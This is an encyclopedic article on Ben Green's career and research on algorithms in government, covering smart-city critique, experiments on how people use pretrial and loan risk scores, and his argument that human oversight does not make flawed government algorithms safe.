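# Ben Green: career and work on algorithms in government

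## From Yale and Boston city government to Harvard and Michigan

Ben Green, an assistant professor at the University of Michigan, studies what happens when governments use algorithms to make decisions about people. He is known for his critique of the "smart city", his experiments on how people use algorithmic advice, and his argument that human oversight does not make a flawed government algorithm safe. He is not the Oxford mathematician Ben Green, known for the Green–Tao theorem.

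Much of Green's work concerns risk assessments, which are statistical models that estimate the chance of a bad outcome, such as a defendant missing trial, to inform a human decision-maker. Courts use them in deciding whether to let an arrested person stay free until trial. Judges base this decision partly on the risk that the person will flee or be arrested again, and they often make it within minutes and with little information. The model turns facts such as age, earlier arrests and missed court dates into a score, based on what people with similar records did in the past. Governments buy these tools because they hope for predictions that are more accurate and consistent than an official's hunch, and because a number looks impartial. Green thinks the usual case for them is incomplete. In a 2020 interview for the Ford School's *Meet our new faculty*, he called for evidence on how the algorithms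 affect outcomes in practice, beyond how well they predict.

He came to the subject from the sciences and from city hall.

| Dates | Degree or post |
|---|---|
| 2014 | BS in mathematics and physics, Yale University |
| One year, before 2016 | Department of Transportation, Traffic, and Parking, City of New Haven, Connecticut |
| One summer, before 2016 | Fellow, Data Science for Social Good, University of Chicago, working with the City of Memphis, Tennessee |
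| 2016–2017 | Data scientist, Citywide Analytics Team, City of Boston |
| Until about 2020 | PhD in applied mathematics, with a secondary field in science, technology and society, Harvard University |
| Since about 2017 | Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, Harvard: fellow, then affiliate, now faculty associate |
| 2020–2023 | Postdoctoral scholar, Michigan Society of Fellows, and assistant professor at Michigan's Ford School of Public Policy |
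| During the Michigan fellowship | Research fellow, AI Now Institute, New York University |
| About 2022 | Fellow, Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group in Washington |
| Since August 2023 | Assistant professor, University of Michigan School of Information, with a courtesy post at the Ford School |

Ben Green's faculty page at the University of Michigan School of Information lists both degrees, and *Gun Violence is a ‘Contagious’ Social Epidemic*, a Yale press release reprinted by Neuroscience News, gives his class year. His biography on the Electronic Privacy Information Center's site lists the city jobs and the Center for Democracy & Technology fellowship, and his speaker biography on Response-ability.tech adds the AI Now post. The School of Information announced his present job in *UMSI welcomes new 2023-24 faculty* (2023). The Ford School's page describes his appointment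 there as "by courtesy", which means his main post is in another part of the university. The Berkman Klein Center lists him as a faculty associate.

### Parking meters, blighted homes and ambulances

When New Haven was moving to a cloud-based payment system for its parking meters, it needed the location, rates and hours of every meter but had no complete list. In Opendatasoft's interview *From Smart Cities to Smart Enough Cities*, Green recalled that as an intern he spent a couple of days biking around town to find the meters and write down their ID numbers. He drew the early lesson that the difficulty came from the city's lack of institutional habits for keeping a simple dataset up to date, and had little to do with advanced technology.

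In Memphis, Green worked on a project that used machine learning to identify blighted homes, in support of the city's plans to revive run-down neighborhoods, according to WashingTech's *Ben Green* (2019).

He then spent a year in Boston, from 2016 to 2017 according to Spacing, a Canadian magazine about cities. According to WashingTech's biography, he worked on analytics for public safety operations and on civic engagement strategies for the city's new open data program. The City of Boston's *2016 Year in Review* (2017) lists him among 25 members of the analytics team and describes a project with the city's ambulance service, which faced a growing number of calls. The team studied several years of calls, incidents and outcomes, and the service changed the priority of some calls to keep more ambulances free for serious cases. The city's *2017 Year in Review* (2018) reports that the team's recommendations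 led to a new unit, Squad 80, which works in high-demand areas and connects people who are homeless or have problems with drugs or alcohol to longer-term services. Neither review credits a project to any one person, so Green's share in the ambulance work is uncertain. But the project is close to the data work he later recommended, because the analysis was used to change a service.

Some of Green's Boston colleagues had already lost patience with vendors, and in September 2016 the city issued them a public reply, the Boston Smart City Playbook. The city asked vendors to stop sending salespeople and warned them not to "worship efficiency", because pursuing efficiency assumes that a city has already worked out which services to deliver. Green quotes the document at length in his first book, along with a remark by Jascha Franklin-Hodge, then the city's chief information officer, that Boston's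 smart city strategy was simply its city strategy. Green said of these years, in the Opendatasoft interview, that he arrived as a technologist and came to find the social effects of urban technology more important than the technical questions.

### Open data and gun violence

In two collaborations as a doctoral student, Green still worked as a technical researcher but was increasingly interested in what happens after the analysis.

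The first concerned open data, the records that cities publish for anyone to use. Green, Cunningham and colleagues (2017), in *Open Data Privacy*, which the Berkman Klein Center published as the Open Data Privacy Playbook, explained how cities could publish these records without exposing their residents. Detail makes a record both useful and sensitive. Crime data on sexual assault and domestic violence help researchers and advocates, but if readers can identify a victim, the release may endanger her and discourage others from going to the police. Deleting names does not solve this, since almost any attribute can identify someone when combined with other data. In Nextgov's *A Playbook for How Cities Should Share and Protect Data* (2017), Green, the lead author, said that the threat often came more from people mining public data than from theft.

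The playbook told cities to do four things:

- Weigh the benefits and risks of each dataset before releasing it, and accept that some risk will remain.
- Consider privacy when collecting, storing and deleting data as well as when publishing it, because a public records request can force the release of what a city holds.
- Build the procedure into the organization, with staff training and regular reviews, and judge officials by whether they examined the risks and benefits, instead of by how much data they put out.
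- Involve the public, and explain for each release why the city made it, what good it should do and what protections are in place.

The paper offers a process that a city can document and defend, but no formula for a safe dataset, and it denies that a "correct" decision exists. This leaves much to the judgment of the officials who do the weighing, which is presumably why the last item matters so much.

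The second collaboration was with Thibaut Horel, a fellow doctoral student at Harvard, and Andrew Papachristos, a sociologist then at Yale. They asked whether gun violence spreads from person to person, as an infection does. Their paper appeared in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2017, and their slides, *Modeling Contagion Through Social Networks to Explain and Predict Gunshot Violence*, describe the data and method. They used Chicago police data from 2006 to 2014, with about 1.19 million arrest records covering 462,516 people, and 16,399 shootings with 14,695 victims. They linked two people if police had arrested them together for the same crime. The largest connected part of this network held 138,163 people, of whom 9,773, or 7%, had been shot at least once.

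To this network they fitted a Hawkes process, a model in which each event raises the chance of further events for a while. Seismologists use the same idea for aftershocks. In general form, the rate at which person *i* is at risk of being shot at time *t* is

λᵢ(t) = μ(t) + Σⱼ k(i, j) · g(t − tⱼ)

μ(t) is a background rate, which in this study rose and fell with the seasons. The sum runs over everyone *j* in the network who was shot earlier, at time tⱼ. k(i, j) is larger when the two people are close in the network, and g shrinks as time passes. After fitting the model, the researchers could estimate whether the background rate or earlier victims contributed more to each shooting, and which earlier victim was the most likely "infector".

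They attributed 7,016 shootings, 63% of those in the network, to social contagion. Victims were shot a mean of 125 days and a median of 83 days after their infector. Most chains included only one person, while 680 included more. The mean chain length was 2.7 people, and the longest chain had 469.

The 63% is a model's estimate, and nobody observed a transmission. Two friends in the same dispute may be shot a month apart for the same reason, and such a model will tend to count the second shooting as contagion from the first. The prediction test is firmer evidence. For each day, the researchers ranked everyone in the network by risk and checked how many victims fell in the top 1%. That group included 4.3% of victims under a model that used only demographic facts, 5.3% under the contagion model, and 6.5% under a combination of the two. Timing and social ties therefore add information. Yet even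 the best model missed more than nine victims in ten, so its rankings are a poor basis for treating anyone as a known future victim, let alone a future offender.

Green told Communications of the ACM that "you can't just arrest your way out of the problem of gun violence", and pointed out that the study had modeled who gets shot, not who shoots. The slides recommend social services for people at high risk instead of more police surveillance, and they warn that police "heat lists" of dangerous people carry the bias of past policing. That warning also applies to the study's own data, because arrest records define its network. Green's policy conclusion does not follow from the numbers alone, since a city could give the same ranking to social workers or to a patrol unit.

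### *The Smart Enough City*

A city can use the same technique for different purposes, and the choice between them is a central subject of Green's *The Smart Enough City* (2019), which MIT Press published while he was still a doctoral candidate. A smart city is usually marketed as one that collects data through sensors and apps and uses algorithms to run its services more efficiently. Green argues that promoters of this idea wear "tech goggles", meaning that they see every urban problem as a technology problem and so look only for technological solutions.

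Green also describes how the goggles sustain themselves, through a cycle in which a belief produces technology that then strengthens the belief. He illustrates this with a story from the political scientist James C. Scott. Around 1800, German officials worried about a shortage of wood came to believe that mathematics could maximize a forest's yield. They replaced the mixed woodland, which was hard to measure, with even rows of uniform trees. Production soared, foresters elsewhere copied the method, and people began to think of a forest as a stock of timber. After one or two generations of trees, roughly a century, yields collapsed because the planners had removed the undergrowth and wildlife that kept the soil fertile. Green finds the same pattern in the twentieth-century planners Le Corbusier and Robert Moses, who thought their designs were above politics.

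MIT researchers simulated the Boston intersection of Massachusetts and Columbus avenues with self-driving cars that coordinate with one another and pass through without traffic lights. Harvard Magazine's *Cities Too Smart for Their Own Good* reports Green's objection that the simulation had no people in it. The real corner has crosswalks, cyclists and shops. To compute the best way to run it, an engineer must first decide whose delay counts, and an engineer who counts only cars has decided who gets the street before the calculation begins. The result then looks like a finding about efficiency, although it rests on a political choice that residents might have wanted to debate. Green sees the same problem in the startup investor Y Combinator's plan to "design the best possible city given the constraints of existing laws," which treats city design as an optimization problem even though people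 disagree about what a city is for.

The book proposes five aims for cities as alternatives to the smart city and gives each a chapter. A *livable* city addresses the obstacles that keep people from jobs and doctors, without assuming that faster car traffic will remove them. A *democratic* city gives residents power over decisions: in Vallejo, California, they help decide how to spend part of the budget, whereas an app for reporting broken streetlights does not give them more power. A *just* city uses prediction to help vulnerable people instead of policing them more heavily. A *responsible* city limits the data that it and its contractors collect. Green warns about LinkNYC, the New York kiosks that offer free Wi-Fi while collecting data on their users; people who cannot afford a data plan are the least free to refuse. An *innovative* city changes how its departments work. *Cities Are Not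 Technology Problems*, an extract from the book in Metropolis, gives the example of Seattle, which improved its services for homeless people by restructuring contracts with the organizations that provide them.

Green proposes a "limited tech test" for deciding on a particular purchase. City leaders should imagine getting the same outcome without the technology, then ask whether that outcome would still be innovative and whether its effects would be desirable. They should go ahead only if both answers are yes.

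His main example for the just city is Johnson County, Kansas, which he contrasts with PredPol, a program that predicts where crimes will occur. StateScoop's *‘Smart city’ technology alone cannot solve social problems, author argues* (2019) reports that departments using PredPol often end up sending more officers into low-income areas. Johnson County started with a different problem, which was that many people were passing between the jail, the ambulance service and the mental health system, and no agency could see the whole pattern. In 2016 the county combined the three sets of records for the first time, with help from Data Science for Social Good, the Chicago program that had earlier sent Green to Memphis. Matthew Bauman (2017), who worked on the project, explains that the team trained a model on past records to rank people who had been in contact with both mental health services and the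 criminal justice system by their risk of returning to jail within a year. The county expected to be able to help about 200 people, so the team focused on the 200 at highest risk. NACo's *Early Intervention System* (2017), an award notice from the National Association of Counties, reports that the model clearly outperformed random selection.

Without the algorithm, Johnson County would still have a program of outreach to people with mental illness before they are jailed, which would be new and worthwhile even if a clerk drew up the list by hand. PredPol without its algorithm would leave more patrols in poor neighborhoods, which is what the police were doing before. Only Johnson County's program passes the test, although both rely on machine learning and on records shaped by past policing. For Green, the decisive difference is what the government does to the people the model picks out.

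The case is less complete as evidence that the program worked, because a model can rank people well even if the outreach that follows has no effect. When Robert Sullivan, the county's corrections director, described the system, the county was still preparing to put it into operation in 2018, so Green was praising a design with a short record. The case is also in tension with his privacy playbook, since a file that combines jail, ambulance and psychiatric data is about as sensitive as any a county can make.

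Reviews of the book were favorable. The architect Sean Ruthen, writing in Spacing, thought everyone on a city payroll should read it, but he found it much more concerned with public bureaucracy than with urban and architectural design, and he hoped planners and designers would respond. The book's last chapter partly answers him. It is largely a history of planning, and it sides with Jane Jacobs, the writer who defended the apparent disorder of city streets against planners who wanted to eliminate it. Green's focus on bureaucracy is deliberate. His view, which goes back to the parking meters, is that the dull work of keeping records, training staff and getting departments to share data decides whether technology does any good.

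A harder objection is that the book's history consists almost entirely of failures. Vaccination also came from people with great confidence in science, and it succeeded. Green grants this and says he is criticizing the further belief that scientific knowledge entitles experts to overrule politics. This claim is narrower than the one the book sometimes seems to make, and easier to defend.

His success stories have also held up unevenly. Columbus, Ohio, which won a federal smart city competition in 2016, is his model of a city that put its social goals first. Those goals were ambitious. According to Nonprofit Quarterly (2017), the city wanted better access to doctors, jobs and schools for the poor neighborhood of South Linden, and a 40% cut in infant mortality by 2020. A favorable account of the results in Tomorrow.City reports that 143 pregnant women took part in the program of assisted trips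 to prenatal care. That is consistent with Green's acknowledgment in the book that Columbus would only ease some of its residents' daily difficulties, but it also suggests that asking the right question is not enough for a city to reach its goals.

Green has kept to the argument as the technology has changed. According to the University of Michigan School of Information, he told Politico that when he hears mayors talk about AI he feels as if he is "living in 2016 again". He had begun to change his method, however, before the book came out. Case studies can show what a city chose to do with a prediction, but they reveal little about how a judge or an official reacts to a score. By 2018 he was testing that in experiments with the Harvard computer scientist Yiling Chen.

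## Experiments on how people use risk assessments, 2018 to 2021

Green and Chen asked whether an algorithm's advice improves people's decisions. Most research on risk assessments had examined the accuracy and fairness of the models. But a judge may ignore a score, or follow it for only some defendants, so an accurate model does not guarantee accurate decisions.

The pair called this arrangement "algorithm-in-the-loop", a play on the older computing term "human-in-the-loop". In a human-in-the-loop system, people label photos or correct errors to improve the algorithm, whereas in an algorithm-in-the-loop system, the algorithm advises a person who makes the decision. In *Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, a short summary of their first two studies, Green and Chen (2020) argue that researchers should therefore judge such a system by the quality of the person's decisions.

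### Predicting risk with and without a score

For their first study, *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Chen built a risk assessment similar to those in American courts. They used Justice Department records on 47,141 felony defendants whom courts had released before trial. Of these, 29.8% violated the terms of release by missing court or being arrested again. The model predicted violations from a defendant's age, type of offense, and earlier arrests, convictions and failures to appear in court.

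The model had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.67, which means that if one defendant who violated release and one who did not were chosen at random, the model would give the violator the higher score about two times in three. Coin flips would achieve an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The model's accuracy was comparable to that of COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment, two tools that American courts use.

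In June 2018, 554 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay, made 13,850 predictions about 500 of the defendants. Each worker read 25 short profiles and estimated the chance of a violation in steps of 10%. The profiles gave the model's five inputs along with the defendant's race and gender. A randomly chosen group also saw the model's score. The researchers knew how each case had turned out, and they paid a bonus based on this formula:

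reward = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the defendant violated release and 0 otherwise. A worker who predicts a 30% risk earns 1 − 0.3² = 0.91 if there is no violation and 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 if there is one. Under this rule, workers earn the most on average by reporting the risk they believe is right.

Workers earned an average reward of 0.756 without the score and 0.786 with it, while the model alone averaged 0.807. The false positive rate, the share of defendants without a violation whom a prediction marked as likely violators, was 17.7% without the score, 14.8% with it and 10.1% for the model alone. Even with the score, workers missed about two-fifths of the reward they could have gained by copying the model. Only 23.7% of those who saw the score outperformed the model on their own set of defendants.

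Workers were also poor at judging when to depart from the score. The more confident they were, the worse they tended to do, and their ratings of the model's accuracy were not significantly related to how well it performed on the cases they saw. They did not learn how the cases turned out, which makes this less surprising.

### Disparate interactions

To measure how far the score moved people, Green and Chen compared predictions about the same defendant from workers who had seen the score and workers who had not:

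influence = (t − c) / (r − c)

Here c is the average prediction without the score, t is the average prediction with it, and r is the score. Suppose workers put a defendant's risk at 30% on their own, the model puts it at 50%, and workers who see the score say 42%. The influence is (42 − 30) / (50 − 30) = 0.6, so the score moved the average prediction 60% of the way to the model's. An influence of 0 means workers ignored the score, and 1 means they adopted it.

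The average influence was 0.61. When the model predicted a lower risk than unaided workers did, its influence was nearly the same for Black and white defendants. When it predicted a higher risk, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. Green and Chen use the term "disparate interactions" for cases where people respond differently to the same advice depending on the race of the person they are judging. Because of these interactions, a model that passes every fairness test on its own could still widen racial gaps.

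The effect on the predictions themselves was small. When the score was higher than the unaided estimate, it raised the average prediction by 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 points for white defendants. The difference in influence appeared only when the score was about 10 points above the unaided estimate.

Workers also predicted a higher risk than the model more often for Black defendants (30.0% of the time) than for white defendants (22.0%). But race had no significant relationship with these departures once Green and Chen accounted for other facts about the defendant. Workers tended to go above the score for people who were younger, faced a violent charge, or had more arrests, convictions and missed court dates. The model had already taken those records into account, so workers were in effect counting them twice. Because Black defendants in the data had longer records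 on average, this mistake affects them more, even if workers feel no hostility toward them. On the influence measure, however, the score pulled predictions upward more strongly for Black defendants even after the researchers accounted for criminal record.

### Changing how people see the score

Better presentation might have solved these problems, and the second study tested several ways of doing it. Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), first set out three principles that good decisions with an algorithm should satisfy:

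- **Accuracy:** people should make better predictions with the algorithm than without it.
- **Reliability:** people should be able to tell how well they and the algorithm are performing, and should rely on the algorithm accordingly.
- **Fairness:** people should respond to the algorithm without bias by race, gender or other sensitive traits.

In March 2019, 1,156 online workers predicted violations of pretrial release and 732 predicted whether borrowers would default on loans from Lending Club. Each worker judged 40 cases under one of six conditions. The scores below use the same formula as the reward in the first study.

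| Condition | What the worker saw or did | Pretrial | Loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Profile only | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Score only | Profile and the model's score | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Default | Answer already set to the model's score, but open to change | No significant difference from score only | No significant difference from score only |
| Update | Own prediction first, then the score and a second prediction | 0.782 | 0.813 |
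| Explanation | Score, with the facts that raised or lowered it | No significant difference from score only | No significant difference from score only |
| Feedback | Score, then the true outcome after each prediction | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| Model alone | | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Only the accuracy criterion was met with any consistency. Every form of advice improved on the baseline except feedback in the pretrial setting. Feedback failed because each outcome was a yes or no, and after seeing the first one many workers began to predict 0% or 100%, for which the formula gives a heavy penalty when they are wrong. The update condition worked best, partly because it trained people. Even the predictions they made before seeing the score for a case were better than those of workers who never saw a score.

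These gains look modest compared with giving every case the same estimate. In the pretrial sample, 32.3% of defendants violated release, so someone who answered 30% every time would have scored about 0.78, the same as workers in the update condition and higher than workers who saw only the risk score. The same answer in the loans setting would have scored about 0.81. Much of the model's help may therefore have come from correcting people's sense of how common violations and defaults are, and less from helping them distinguish between cases.

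No condition satisfied the reliability principle. Among workers who received explanations, those in the loans setting relied more on the score when it was more accurate, but those in the pretrial setting relied on it less. No condition satisfied the fairness principle either, though Green and Chen could test it only in the pretrial setting because the loan records did not include race. When workers saw the score without further help and it was higher than the unaided estimate, its influence was 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants. Asking workers for their own prediction first reduced that gap from 0.38 to 0.07, and a court could adopt this procedure without changing its model.

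### From predicting risk to making a decision

A judge deciding whether to release someone must estimate the risk and weigh it against the person's liberty, job and family, and no dataset contains the right answer. Supporters of risk assessments usually assume that a score improves the estimate without changing how the judge weighs it. Green and Chen tested that assumption with 2,140 online workers in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021). Some participants considered pretrial release, and others considered government loans for home improvement, where the aim of helping low-income applicants conflicts with avoiding defaults.

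A score can lead to more detention in two ways. It can raise people's estimate of a defendant's risk, or it can make them less willing to accept a given level of risk. The decisions alone do not show which has happened. Asking each worker for both a risk estimate and a decision would not solve the problem, because being asked for an estimate would make workers think harder about risk even if they never saw a score.

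Green and Chen therefore divided the workers in each setting into four groups. Two groups estimated risk, one with the score and one without it. The other two made yes-or-no decisions, again with and without the score. For each defendant or applicant, the average estimate from one group stood in for the risk perceived by the deciders who had received the same advice. The researchers then fitted a model of this form:

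log-odds of detention or rejection = a + b · risk + c · shown + d · (risk × shown)

"Shown" is 1 if the worker saw the score and 0 otherwise. If a score changes only people's estimates of risk, c and d should be zero, because two people who perceive the same risk will decide alike whether or not they saw a score. If c is positive and d is zero, seeing the score leads to more rejections at every level of risk. A positive d means that seeing the score makes decisions more sensitive to increases in risk.

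In the loans setting, workers who had not seen the score had an 8.7% chance of rejecting an applicant with a perceived risk of 30%, compared with 18.8% for workers who had seen it. In the pretrial setting, seeing the score made workers' decisions more sensitive to perceived risk. It lowered the chance of detention by 6.3 percentage points for a defendant with a perceived risk of 30% and raised it by 8.7 points at a perceived risk of 60%. Workers did not seem to notice the change. Those who saw a score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk, even though they gave risk more weight in their own decisions.

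The two headline results come from simulations that compare this behavior with a hypothetical case in which the score improves estimates and changes nothing else. Both figures are in percentage points:

- The gap between Black and white detention rates rose by 1.9 points, from 5.6 to 7.5. In relative terms this is an increase of about a third.
- The share of loan applications that workers approved fell by 8.3 points, because rejections rose from 14.9% to 23.2%. In relative terms this is about 10% fewer loans.

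In the loan setting, the simulated rejection rate without any algorithm was 22.2%, so introducing the score reduced loans by only 1.0 point. Most of the 8.3 points is a benefit that better predictions should have brought but did not. In the pretrial setting, the change in how people weighed risk reduced detention by 4.9 points for white defendants and 3.0 points for Black defendants, which widened the racial gap.

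In the loans experiment, the score reduced the average estimate of default risk from 38.5% to 24.3% but barely changed the rejection rate. Green and Chen infer that the people deciding on loans became more cautious. Another possible explanation is that they partly ignored the score, since people who have to say yes or no may pay less attention to a number on the screen than people who have to give a number. Under either explanation, more accurate predictions did not lead to more loans, which is the most important finding for a government considering buying such a tool.

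### Evidence from real judges

None of the participants in these experiments were judges, which Green and Chen acknowledge as a major limitation. Judges have more experience and may be warier of statistical advice. In a survey Green and Chen cite, fewer than 10% of judges believed a statistical tool could predict risk better than they could. Judges also see a defendant's name and face, which could make racial bias stronger than it was in the experiments.

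Green and Chen reply that judges and financial professionals show many of the same biases as laypeople. They cite an earlier experiment in which 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions. Seeing a risk score made the judges more likely to incarcerate a poor defendant and less likely to incarcerate a well-off one. Green and Chen also defend experiments with laypeople as an early test that an agency can run quickly, before a tool affects anyone. In their 2020 summary, they call such experiments "no substitute for in situ evaluations".

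The profiles also gave workers almost nothing that the model lacked, apart from race and gender. But a judge can read a police officer's account of the arrest and hear from lawyers about the defendant's job and family. The usual argument for human discretion is that this kind of knowledge can correct a score, and the experiments could not test that claim.

In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that they believe is the first of a risk assessment in a real court. Court staff calculated the Public Safety Assessment for every case but gave the judge a printout with the risk scores and a recommendation only if the case number ended in an even digit. The judge then chose between cash bail and a signature bond, a written promise to return to court. In the first 1,891 cases,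 the judge chose a signature bond in 705 of 943 cases without the printout and in 705 of 948 cases with it. The printout also had no substantial effect on racial differences in the decisions.

It is harder to find out whether the decisions became more accurate, because when a judge sets cash bail, nobody can observe what the person would have done on a signature bond. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) uses randomization to address this problem. Because cases are assigned at random, the two groups should contain the same share of people who would offend if released on a signature bond. If fewer people in one group receive a signature bond and then offend, the judge must have set bail for more of the would-be offenders in that group. Subtracting this difference from the difference in total bail orders gives the difference in unnecessary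 bail between the groups.

The printout did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy as measured by this method. The judge agreed with the recommendation in about 76% of cases after seeing it and 70% without seeing it. Following the recommendation automatically would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's own decisions did. These figures are provisional because Ben-Michael and colleagues used interim data and present the results as an illustration of their method.

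The trial supports Green and Chen's general point that a score's effect depends on what people do with it, but it fits their specific results less well. Their online workers improved with advice but still did worse than the model. The Dane County judge was already doing better than the recommendation and did not improve with it. The judge's extra information may explain part of this difference. The recommendation itself may explain another part, because it combines the risk scores with a policy choice about how much risk the county will tolerate.

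Recommendations of this kind can have a large effect of their own. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail decisions in Kentucky in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2024). Judges there already saw whether a defendant was at low, moderate or high risk when a law of June 2011 added a recommendation against money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants (McKay 2025, *Who decides?*). The recommendation applied to scores up to 13 on a scale from 0 to 24. Albright compared defendants just below and just above this cutoff, before and after the law. The predictions had not changed, but decisions not to set money bail rose by about 50% for defendants just below the cutoff.

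Albright's explanation is that the recommendation let judges share the blame with the legislature if a released defendant committed a crime. Green and Chen's experiments could not have detected this effect, because their participants were online workers with no reputation to protect and their models gave a number without recommending a decision.

The Kentucky results also bear on disparate interactions, because Black defendants benefited less from the recommendation than white defendants with identical scores. Green and Chen had cited an earlier paper by Albright on Kentucky as a sign that judges behave like the online workers in their experiments. In the 2024 study, however, the gap came mainly from differences between judges, because those who saw more Black defendants were less likely to follow the recommendation. A risk assessment could therefore widen racial gaps across a state even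 if each judge treated Black and white defendants alike.

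## The case against relying on human oversight, 2021 to 2026

Green and Chen had found that people who see a risk score are poor at judging when to depart from it. Meanwhile, many governments were writing rules that let an agency use an algorithm as long as a person reviews its output, on the theory that the person will catch its mistakes. Green (2022) argued in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, first posted in 2021, that most of the evidence contradicts this theory. According to the Ford School, the paper won a Privacy Papers for Policymakers Award from the Future of Privacy Forum.

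Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm gives a particular prediction or decision. The term covers a judge deciding whether to follow a recommendation to release a defendant, but not a city council voting on whether the court should have the tool.

### What 41 policies require

Green collected 41 documents: 23 proposed or enacted laws, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten manuals, court rulings and other papers on contested American risk assessments. He found them through searches, news stories and academic articles, so they are not a random sample, though they show which kinds of rule were common. He then sorted them by what they mainly require of the human.

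Twenty of the laws restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. The best known is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law, which gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to such decisions when they are significantly affected. Green objects that this restriction misses most of the controversial tools, because the judges and social workers who use them already make the final decision. An agency can also avoid the restriction by having an employee approve the computer's output. Twelve of the laws let people request a human review afterward, but someone who has wrongly lost a benefit must know about this right and then wait for a remedy.

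Fourteen documents stress human discretion, including all ten on American risk assessments. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, for example, requires a person to have the final say on federal decisions that are likely to have a high impact. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which uses a model to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate, emphasizes that its supervisors have "full discretion".

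The other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, as Washington State does in its law on government use of facial recognition. None defines the word precisely. Together, they suggest that a reviewer must be able to overrule the algorithm, understand how it works, and consider all the relevant information without relying on the algorithm's answer.

### The two flaws

Green calls his two objections "flaws", and the second depends on the first. The argument runs as follows:

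1. These policies permit a risky algorithm on the condition that a person oversees it.
2. Oversight reduces the risk only if people can recognize bad outputs and correct them.
3. Most research finds that people cannot do this reliably.
4. The policies therefore make flawed algorithms look safe enough to use without making them safe.
5. Because a frontline employee formally makes the decision, that employee takes the blame for failures that began with the vendor or the agency's leaders.

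Much of the evidence about people's limits concerns automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system and check its output too little. People may fail to act because the system gave no alert (an omission error) or follow its bad advice despite evidence against it (a commission error). Green cites a study of live facial recognition in London, where police judged matches correct three times as often as they were. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

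People also overrule algorithms when they shouldn't. In several American jurisdictions, judges have often overridden recommendations to release defendants, and they have tended to be harsher toward Black defendants than toward white defendants with the same score. Green's claim is therefore broader than automation bias, since he argues that people both defer to algorithms and overrule them in the wrong cases.

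This makes the problem hard to fix with rules. British and European guidance warns that if reviewers agree with an algorithm too often, regulators may treat its decisions as solely automated. That gives staff a reason to disagree more often, but it does not help them judge when to disagree. Green thinks that if an agency trusts an algorithm only when staff frequently correct it, the agency should improve the algorithm or stop using it. Explaining the algorithm's output does not solve the problem either, since several studies found that explanations made people trust the algorithm more even when it was wrong.

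The Austrian Public Employment Service had an algorithm for deciding what help to give job seekers, which it promoted as objective and precise. When the public raised concerns, the agency described the algorithm as a "second opinion" that staff would review. An agency that makes both claims can take credit for the algorithm's successes and attribute its failures to employees.

### A sentence in Wisconsin and an arrest in Detroit

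In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that a judge could use the COMPAS risk score in sentencing, provided the score informed the sentence without determining it. The court also required a list of known concerns about COMPAS to accompany the score. It upheld Loomis's own sentence, reasoning that the trial court "would have imposed the same sentence regardless" of the score.

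Green finds a contradiction here. A score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no reason to use one if it may accompany only sentences that the judge would have reached anyway. This is a strong objection to the court's reason for upholding Loomis's sentence, but a weaker one to the general rule, because judges often let evidence such as a psychologist's report influence a sentence without settling it. Green's better argument against the rule comes from experiments in which people who saw a score gave more weight to risk without noticing, which suggests that a judge may sincerely try to limit a score's influence and fail.

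The Detroit case is about who was blamed for an algorithm's error. Police there arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect, in the first known arrest of this kind in the United States. The three companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators. The chief described "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer.

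Green agrees that the officers should have investigated properly, but he holds the chief and the vendors more responsible. They had introduced a technology known to be less accurate on Black faces in the American city with the largest share of Black residents. The chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. In the chief's defense, a tool with that record can still produce useful leads if officers treat every match as an unverified tip, but the London study suggests that they often do not. Green's case for banning the technology does not depend on this, because he considers such police surveillance unjust even when it is accurate.

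### Institutional oversight

Green proposes "institutional oversight", in which an agency must justify a high-stakes algorithm in writing and win public approval before using it. He does not want agencies to let the algorithm run without a human.

The agency first checks for red lines, meaning uses that no amount of accuracy or review could make acceptable. Green puts police facial recognition and predictive policing in this category. If the proposed use crosses no red line, the agency asks how much the decision depends on individual discretion and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Trustworthiness here means that rigorous tests show accurate and fair predictions, that outsiders can inspect the code and training data, and that the standard of proof rises with the stakes. Green combines the answers in a table:

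| | Low need for discretion | High need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide; the algorithm plays a part only if rigorous research shows a benefit | People decide without the algorithm |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm makes most or all decisions | People decide; the algorithm plays a part only if rigorous research shows a benefit |

Under Green's proposal, the agency must test how people work with an algorithm before adopting it. Green suggests starting with laypeople online, as he and Chen did, then testing the most promising arrangement on practitioners in a lab. The agency could adopt the tool only if the results suggested that people made better decisions with it and could perform the oversight expected of them. It would then monitor the tool's use, for example by checking whether staff override the algorithm more often for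 one racial group.

Finally, the agency publishes its case and seeks approval. For local governments, Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to report on a proposed surveillance technology and get the City Council's consent after a public meeting. For state and federal agencies, he suggests the procedure they already use for new regulations, where they publish a proposal, take comments and explain how the final version responds to them.

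Suppose a city wants to predict which water mains will burst so that it can replace them first. This use crosses no obvious red line and requires little discretion about individuals, and the city can check the predictions against later breaks. If the predictions are accurate, the table supports letting the model set most of the replacement order. The stakes may even be too low to require the full procedure.

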